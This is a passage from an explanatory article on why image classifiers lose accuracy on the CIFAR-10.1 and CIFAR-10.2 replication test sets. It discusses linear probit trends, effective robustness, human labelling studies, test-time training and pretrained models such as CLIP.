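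Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, show that the accuracies fall approximately on a line under weaker assumptions. The first assumption is that a better classifier correctly labels almost every image that a worse one does. If this held exactly for three classifiers with original accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95%, the second would correctly label every image the first does, plus another 5% of the test set, and the third would add a further 5%.

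If both groups are 1.7 times as common in the new test set, each step up adds 8.5 points of accuracy on that set, and the three classifiers lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.7. If the factors are 1.8 and 1.6, the steps are 9 and 8 points, and the middle classifier is only half a point off the line through the other two. The second assumption is that the factors do not differ too much. Neither assumption is enough alone. If one group became much more common and the other vanished, the three classifiers would be far from a line, even if each still correctly classified every image that the weaker ones did.

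The first assumption fits CIFAR-10 well. In every pair drawn from 30 of the classifiers, the less accurate classifier got right, and the more accurate one got wrong, fewer than 8% of the images. For most pairs, the share was at most about 4%. The second assumption fits less well, because some groups that made up less than 3% of the original images are much more common in CIFAR-10.1. With bounds wide enough to cover all the groups, Mania and Sra's formula would allow the middle classifier in the example to be about 9 points off the line. The actual classifiers are much closer to the line, so the theory explains why a rough line is unsurprising but not why this one is so tight.

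Mania and Sra also question whether the probit scale has any special meaning. For 66 ImageNet classifiers, a line fitted on the probit scale has an R² of 0.998, while two line segments fitted to the plain percentages have an R² of 0.997. Mania and Sra's own bounds also happen to follow a curve much like the probit one. A good probit fit is therefore weak evidence that image difficulties follow a normal curve.

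*Accuracy on the Line* offers a third, geometric explanation. Its theoretical model has two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and classifiers that separate the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction. When d is large, that direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to a boundary chosen without knowledge of it, so the movement hardly affects which points end up on which side. The rescaling multiplies every probit score by the same factor, so the old and new scores fall near a line, with departures that shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

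This model predicts that the accuracies will stay on a line if the added noise has the same pattern of variation as the images, but not if it is ordinary random noise, which changes the relative amount of variation in different directions. When the team added each kind of noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.93 for the matched noise and 0.44 for the ordinary noise.

### How general the line is

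The same study tested whether lines appear outside careful reproductions of a test set. The researchers trained about 1,900 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and more than a thousand on other data. They found that R² on the probit scale varied widely with the kind of shift:

| Original test images | Shifted test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, with pictures from ImageNet in nine of the ten classes | 0.995 |
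| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet in the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, scored on the worst region of the world | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with ordinary random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples from three hospitals | Samples from another hospital | 0.40 |

On the tissue samples, classifiers with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% at the new one. Averaging each classifier's accuracy over ten training runs did not reduce the spread. So testing on different data does not always produce a line. CIFAR-10.1 is one of the shifts for which accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on the new one almost completely.

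For these shifts, ordinary changes to training move a classifier along the line. The researchers varied the size of the networks, the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters. They also tested a network after each of its 350 passes through the training images and trained others on as few as 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10.2, all these classifiers stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99.

### Effective robustness

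Since a better original score nearly always brings a better new score, a method can raise accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 without doing anything specific about the shift. Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the term effective robustness in 2020 for the part of a classifier's new accuracy that the trend does not predict:

effective robustness = new accuracy − F(a × F⁻¹(original accuracy) + b)

Here F⁻¹ converts an accuracy to its probit score, and a and b are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to ordinary classifiers, which are trained only on the original training images. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however small its accuracy drop.

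A classifier's effective robustness depends on the scale used to fit the line. AutoAugment PyramidNet scored 95.5% on the new test images. A straight line fitted to plain percentages predicts 93.6%, which gives an effective robustness of 1.9 points. The probit line fitted to the same 34 classifiers predicts 95.0%, which reduces the effective robustness to half a point, well within the margin of error. All 34 classifiers are within two points of the probit line.

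Training a network to resist one kind of change to images does not necessarily help it with another. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. Its accuracies fell almost exactly on the line for CIFAR-10.1.

The clearest exceptions to the linear pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* are models trained on images from outside CIFAR-10. They include CLIP, a pair of OpenAI models trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class.

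| Kind of model | Position on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, then retrained on CIFAR-10 | On the line |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 and unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images | One on the line, two above it |
| CLIP, unchanged or with only its final layer trained on CIFAR-10 | Above the line |
| Trained only on ImageNet pictures of the ten classes | Above the line |
| Trained on all of ImageNet and used unchanged | Furthest above the line |

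The two models above the line in the second row were below it on CIFAR-10.2, so their advantage may not be real. They were also the most accurate models in the study, and even a good probit line may not fit perfectly at the highest accuracies.

The ImageNet networks in the last row are the most informative. They were never trained on CIFAR-10 images, and the researchers restricted their answers to ImageNet classes that correspond to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These networks still lost accuracy, but less than the line predicts. *Accuracy on the Line* infers that the drop has two parts, one because training on CIFAR-10 somewhat favours the original images and one because the new images are harder for current methods. The second part cannot come from tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set, because these networks were developed for other benchmarks.

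The first part of that inference is less secure, because a model can rise above the line by making mistakes unrelated to difficulty. Replacing half of VGG-15's answers with random guesses would lower its accuracy to 51.5% on the original images and about 47.5% on the new ones. A probit shift of −0.46 predicts only about 34% on the new images, so this worse classifier would have an effective robustness of nearly 14 points. ImageNet networks receive enlarged, blurry CIFAR-10 pictures and use class definitions that do not quite match CIFAR-10's. If those problems cause errors on easy and hard images alike, they would move the networks above the line in the same way.

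Good models with effective robustness were rare when these studies appeared. Mania and Sra describe CLIP as the only model with improved robustness on ImageNetV2, and report no significant gain for several others trained on large datasets. They suggest that CLIP may make different mistakes from earlier models. If so, the assumption behind their explanation of the line would not apply to it. In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* conjectured that models trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 alone will stay within about one point of the curve on CIFAR-10.1. The conjecture does not cover models trained on other data, which now include most leading image models.

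## Harder, different, or a failure of robustness?

The old and new images come from different distributions. This difference has three common interpretations, each of which leads to a testable prediction.

- **Harder images.** The new test set has more pictures that are difficult for any learner, such as pictures of small or half-hidden objects. A network would do worse on them even after training on many similar pictures.
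- **Different images.** The new pictures are no harder in themselves, but they differ in some systematic way from the ones the networks learned from. Training on them would close the gap.
- **A failure of robustness.** The change would not trouble a competent viewer. People would keep their accuracy on the new images while classifiers lose theirs.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose the new test set has more dogs photographed from above. These pictures are different from most of the training data, because few training images show that view. If people recognise the dogs easily, the classifiers' mistakes are also a failure of robustness.

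### Separating difficulty from novelty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, give a formal version of the distinction between harder and different. They sort images into levels of difficulty and write a classifier's overall accuracy as a weighted sum:

accuracy = the sum, over all levels h, of p(h) × a(h)

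Here p(h) is the share of images at difficulty level h, and a(h) is the classifier's accuracy on them. If a new test set is only harder, p(h) shifts towards the harder levels and a(h) stays the same, as with the invented classifier that always scored 96% on easy pictures and 56% on hard ones. If the images at a given level are of a new kind, a(h) can change too, and then reweighting the old results by the new p(h) will not predict the new accuracy.

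In their CIFAR-10 illustration, a convolutional network scored 77% on ordinary images and 69% on a version with extra hard ones. The training images for that version also included more hard ones, and the network got better at them, but its overall accuracy still fell, as the harder-images reading predicts.

The method needs a measure of difficulty, and Mehrbakhsh and colleagues use the average error of many models on each image. For CIFAR-10.1, this would be nearly circular. If an image's difficulty is the share of the 34 classifiers that get it wrong, then their average accuracy on images with a difficulty of 30% is 70% in either test set by definition, even if the new images are of a completely new kind. A convincing test needs evidence from outside this group of classifiers, such as from people or from networks trained on new images.

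### Training on the new images

In the most direct test, Recht and colleagues (2018) added 1,010 of the new images, drawn at random but balanced across the classes, to the 50,000 training images. They retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011 new images. They did this twice, with different random splits, and got accuracies of 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

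The 2018 paper treats this as further evidence that there is no large distribution shift. The 2019 paper adds another possibility, that the network cannot learn the new distribution. But the experiment may also have been too small to show much, since the extra images made up only 2% of the training data.

To see how little 2% could reveal, suppose that error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of training images, which is only a rough rule. Let w be the number of ordinary training images that one new image is worth when the network has to classify other new images. Then:

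error after retraining = 15.1% × √(50,000 / (50,000 + 1,010 × w))

The error falls by about 0.15 points if each new image is worth no more than an ordinary one, and by about 1.3 points if it is worth ten. Each new image would have to be worth more than 200 ordinary ones to bring the error down to 6.4%, this network's rate on the original test set.

The measured gains were 0.2 and 0.5 points. With 1,011 test images, each score has a 95% margin of about 2.2 points, so the experiment cannot show whether a new image helps training as much as one ordinary image or as much as ten. It is evidence against a simple version of the idea that the new images are different, in which they all share an obvious quirk. If they all had a blue tint that confused the network, training on a hundred examples per class would probably have fixed the problem.

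A better design would train one network on old images and another on the same number of new ones, then test both networks on both test sets. If the new images are harder, both networks should do better on the old test images. If the new images are merely different, each network should do better on images like the ones it trained on. CIFAR-10.1 is too small for this, because it has only about 200 images per class and some of them would be needed for testing.

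### A second replication

Lu, Nott and colleagues published CIFAR-10.2 with a 2020 workshop paper, *Harder or Different?*, whose title names the two explanations for the accuracy drop. The dataset is large enough to train on, and its online repository, *CIFAR 10.2*, provides 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Like those in CIFAR-10.1, the images come from Tiny Images. The repository gives each image's keyword and position in that collection, so anyone who still has a copy of Tiny Images can trace it.

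By the same rough rule, adding all 10,000 training images to CIFAR-10 would cut a 15.1% error rate by 1.3 percentage points if each is worth no more than an ordinary image, and by 6.4 points if each is worth ten. A test set of 2,000 images is easily large enough to detect that difference.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the new images than the usual trend predicts. This suggests that part of the drop comes from training on the original CIFAR-10 images and part from the new images being harder. *Accuracy on the Line* also cites Lu and colleagues' 2020 paper, which shares two of its authors, as support for this conclusion.

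The effect of training on CIFAR-10 is harder to isolate, since blurry pictures and mismatched classes may also explain the ImageNet networks' smaller drop. But *Accuracy on the Line* also cites concurrent work that tracked networks trained on a general collection as they were adapted to a specific dataset. As training went on, the networks gained accuracy but lost effective robustness. One would expect this if training on the original images teaches a network some patterns that work better on those images than on the new ones.

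*Deephys* compared the individual units of a network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. The units responded to almost identical features in both sets, such as dogs or planes, and the comparison found little new in CIFAR-10.2. This is weak evidence that the later images are harder rather than different, because a unit that responds to dogs in both sets may still respond less reliably to dogs in unusual poses.

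With only CIFAR-10.1, any explanation of the accuracy drop might depend on how two graduate students chose images. CIFAR-10.2, the second replication, makes that less likely, because other annotators produced a set with a similar drop and an equally tight linear relationship between original and new accuracy. But the two replications are not fully independent, because Ludwig Schmidt worked on both and both teams chose from images that the students who labeled CIFAR-10 had already gone through. CIFAR-10.2 also seems to contain many wrong labels, which would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to difficulty or novelty.

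### Human accuracy

Whether the accuracy drop is a failure of robustness depends on how well people classify the new images. If people also do worse on them, the classifiers' lower scores are not evidence of a weakness specific to classifiers.

In the only direct comparison, Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students from three research groups at Berkeley to label the 500 original images and 115 new images that classifiers found hardest. Four students did better on the original images and five on the new ones. Average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images, which the 2019 paper reports as a gap of −0.8.

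Scores varied far more between students than between the two sets of images. The best student got 85% of the original images right and the worst 67%. With only 115 new images, each student's score on that set has a 95% margin of error of about eight or nine points. The team calls the study preliminary, but others have described it more strongly. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* says that people are equally accurate on the two test sets, but nobody has measured this.

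The larger problem is that the students saw only the hardest 5% or so of each set. Return to the test sets in which hard pictures make up 10% of the old images and 25% of the new ones. Suppose people get 99% of easy pictures right and 78% of hard ones. Their accuracy would be:

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 78% = 96.9% on the old test set

0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 78% ≈ 93.8% on the new test set

People would lose about three points. But the hardest 5% of either set would contain only hard pictures, so people would score 78% on both, and the experiment would show no difference. If difficulty varies continuously, the hardest 5% of a harder set should also be somewhat harder. Even then, 115 images are too few to detect a difference of a few points.

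Most of the classifiers' extra mistakes must also be on images that the students did not see. If VGG-15 mislabels 80% of the hardest original images and all of the hardest new ones, the 500 original images contribute 4.0 points to its error rate and the 115 new ones contribute 5.7. The difference accounts for only 1.7 points of its 8.1-point drop in accuracy. The other 6.4 points would come from less difficult images that no student labelled.

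Later studies collected far more human labels, but for the original images:

| Who labelled | Which images | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students, six per image | All 10,000 original test images | 93.9 |
| Mechanical Turk workers, three per image | 10,000 original training images | 81.9–82.8 |
| Nine graduate students | 500 hardest original test images | 77 |
| The same nine students | 115 hardest new images | 78 |

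The top row comes from *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018). Each student practised on training images and then classified 1,000 test images without a time limit, with breaks allowed after every 50. The best network tested scored 97.0%, three points above the students. Networks had trouble with some images that people found extremely easy, but did better than people on some others.

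For the nine-student experiment, Recht and colleagues chose images by how many classifiers got them wrong. This makes people look good next to classifiers, even if people are less accurate overall. It affects the comparison of old and new images less, because the team chose both groups in the same way.

The Mechanical Turk figures, from *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), are about 12 points lower than the students' average, although the original training and test images do not differ systematically. Using different people can therefore change human accuracy by more than VGG-15's entire drop. Comparing human accuracy on the two test sets requires the same people to label both.

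In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created CIFAR-10H, the collection of about 50 human votes for every original test image. They used it to train networks on the full spread of people's answers instead of a single label. The votes could also be used to measure difficulty without relying on classifiers, but only if somebody collected similar votes for the new images.

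Such an experiment would need fairly few labels. With six people labeling each image, CIFAR-10.1 would require about 12,000, a fifth of what Ho-Phuoc collected. A classifier with 93.9% accuracy on the original test set typically scores about 86% on the new one. If people were affected in the same way, they would also score about 86%, and if they were not affected at all, they would stay near 94%. Even one label per image would measure human accuracy to within about 1.5 points, which is enough to distinguish these two outcomes.

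If people did stay at 93.9%, far fewer classifiers would beat them on the new test set than on the original. Of the 34 classifiers in the 2019 study, 21 scored above 93.9% on the original test set, but at most four did on the new one.

### Adapting to each test image

*Test-Time Training*, from 2019, presents its method as the first to improve an existing model's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Its authors thought the shift was too subtle to describe in advance, so they let the network adjust itself to each test image. They first trained a network both to name the object in a picture and to tell whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both tasks share the network's earlier layers. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the program that rotates each picture supplies the angle as the label.

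For every test image, the method then works as follows:

1. Make slightly altered copies of the image and turn them by known angles.
2. Adjust the shared layers in ten small steps so that the network gets better at predicting the angles.
3. Name the object with the adjusted network.
4. Discard the adjustments before the next image.

*Test-Time Training* reports these error rates for a 26-layer ResNet:

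| Version | Original test set, % | New test set, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition only | 8.9 | 17.4 | 8.5 |
| Trained on rotation as well | 8.1 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Adjusted to each test image | 7.9 | 15.9 | 8.0 |

Adjusting to each image let the network classify about 16 more of the 2,000 new images correctly, a gain of 0.8 points. Accuracy on the original images also rose, so the gap between the test sets narrowed by only about half a point. On the probit scale, the three versions shift by −0.41, −0.43 and −0.41. The method made the network a little more accurate but not clearly more robust to the change of test set.

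The same method helped far more with heavy artificial distortions, especially noise and pixelation. These leave a visible trace in every picture, so the network can learn something about the distortion from the picture itself, which it can't do when a set just contains more half-hidden objects. The small gain on CIFAR-10.1 therefore fits better with the explanation that the new images are harder, although it might also reflect the limits of the rotation task. The paper notes that even a person often cannot tell whether a picture of an airplane in the sky has been rotated.

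### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a large general image collection has narrowed the gap more. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that when networks pretrained on ImageNet were trained further on CIFAR-10, their accuracy rose on both the original images and the replications. However, the networks stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies, so their smaller drops are what would be expected from their higher accuracy on the original images.

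The drop in percentage points shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, even if robustness doesn't change. With the typical probit shift of −0.46, a model that scores 99.0% on the original test set would score about 96.9% on the new one, and a model that scores 99.5% would score about 98.3%. These drops are only 2.1 and 1.2 points, but the error rate would more than triple in both cases. Wrong labels also matter more at this level. Between 0.5% and 0.8% of the original labels are probably wrong, so a model that scores 99.5% may have learned to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

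A model that never trained on CIFAR-10 can lose less accuracy on the new images than the line predicts and still score lower on them than a model that did. *CLIPTTA* (2025), which proposes a method for adapting CLIP at test time, reports that one version of the unadapted model scores 89.3% on the original test set. The line predicts about 78% on the new images for a classifier with that score. If CLIP scored 84% on them, it would be six points above the line but still slightly below VGG-15, an ordinary network that scores 84.9%.

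Recent work on adapting such models often measures natural shifts on variants of ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10.1. For example, *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) tests a method for adapting CLIP on four of these variants. The method beats its strongest rival by 0.7 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.7 points on a collection of sketches. It beats another method, BATCLIP, by 2.8 points on ImageNetV2 and 10.2 on the sketches. The choice of adaptation method seems to matter least on ImageNetV2, a careful replication of ImageNet whose images have no common style to adapt to.

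Any CIFAR-10.1 score from a model trained on a large collection also needs a check for overlap between the training and test images. Some of the networks in *Accuracy on the Line* were trained on unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that contains every CIFAR-10.1 image. Unless the test images were removed, the training data may have included them. CLIP's captioned training pictures came from the web, as Tiny Images did, so they could include larger copies of the same photographs, perhaps with captions that name the object.

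Overlap between the training collection and Tiny Images could raise accuracy on both the original and new test images and leave the gap about the same, because both sets come from Tiny Images. But it would weaken the main advantage of CIFAR-10.1, which is that classifiers had never seen its images. Researchers could search the training collection for near-duplicates of the test images and report accuracy with and without them, as Barz and Denzler did for CIFAR-10.

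### Brittle models or a harder exam?

Recht and colleagues, who created CIFAR-10.1, have interpreted the accuracy drop in two ways. In 2018, they called accuracy scores brittle and "susceptible to even minute natural variations in the data distribution". In the abstract of their 2019 paper, they instead attributed the drop to the models' inability to generalise to slightly harder images, although the paper still describes the models as brittle. The first interpretation suggests a fault in the classifiers, while the second is compatible with the new test set simply being harder.

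| Observation | If the exam is harder | If the models are brittle |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking holds, and probit scores fall by similar amounts | Expected | Possible if all the models share one weakness |
| ImageNet networks also lose accuracy | Expected | Possible if the weakness is common to current methods |
| ImageNet networks lose less than the trend predicts | Not expected | Expected if CIFAR-10 training causes the weakness |
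| Students do equally well on the hardest old and new images | Slightly surprising | Expected |
| A small dose of new training images hardly helps | Expected | Also expected |

The single assumption that the new images are harder would explain why the results are so regular. If each classifier had learned its own fragile shortcuts, two classifiers with similar original scores should often have lost very different amounts of accuracy, as happened with the tissue samples from different hospitals. Brittleness would explain the regularity only if random features, AlexNet and the best networks of 2018 all shared much the same weakness.

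Results on ImageNet support the same conclusion. Depending on the selection rule, average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original score to 2 points above it. Recht and colleagues also calculated that they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled images that more than half the workers had selected. If difficulty varies this much among valid images, a drop in score on a newly selected test set does not by itself show that a classifier is fragile.

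Much of the case for brittleness depends on the claim that the shift between the test sets is "minute". The 2019 paper shows 20 images from each CIFAR-10 test set side by side, and the difference is hard to see. But VGG-15 would be expected to misclassify only about one or two of the 20 old images and three of the 20 new ones, so the two grids would look alike even if the new set had twice as many difficult images. The two-sample tests are no better at measuring the size of the shift, because a shift can be hard to detect and still affect many of the images that matter for accuracy.

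The verdict that the classifiers are brittle also relies on a comparison with people. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) cites the 2018 paper to support the claim that human vision is robust in ways that computer vision is not. The 2018 paper did not measure human accuracy. It reported only that the researchers could recognise the hard images, which they had selected themselves. The nine-student experiment came a year later and does not cover most of the images responsible for the accuracy drop.

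Attempts to make networks more robust do not clearly favour either explanation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Resistance to artificial changes such as added noise often gave little or no protection against natural shifts. If the new images are simply harder, there is no reason for training against noise to help. But the result would also make sense if networks had a separate weakness that this training does not address.

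The view that the new images are harder currently explains more of the measurements, but it leaves open whether they are harder for people too or only for machines. If they are harder only for machines, calling them harder is another way of describing a failure of robustness. Results from the ImageNet networks suggest that training on CIFAR-10 also contributes to the drop, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it.
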